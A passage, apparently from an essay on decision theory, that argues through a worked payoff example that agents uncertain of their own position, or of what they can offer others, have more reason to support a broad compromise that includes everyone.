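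The large agreement could hold together because it is easier to find. With a hundred value systems there are about $10^{30}$ possible groups, and only one of them includes everybody. If agent 1 is sure that agent 2 would join it in helping everyone, it expects a payoff of 6 from helping everyone. The shared goal is then worse unless agent 2 is at least 50% likely to choose that goal too.

An agent may also not know which position it is in. Suppose the utilities of the three agents in the first example are on a common scale, and an agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of them. It then expects 4.78 from Nash's solution and 4.33 from the stable outcome, so it would rather include everyone. Once it learns it is agent 1, it would rather leave agent 3 out. A civilisation that knows little about what it can offer others therefore has more reason to support a broad compromise than one that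 knows it has a lot to offer.
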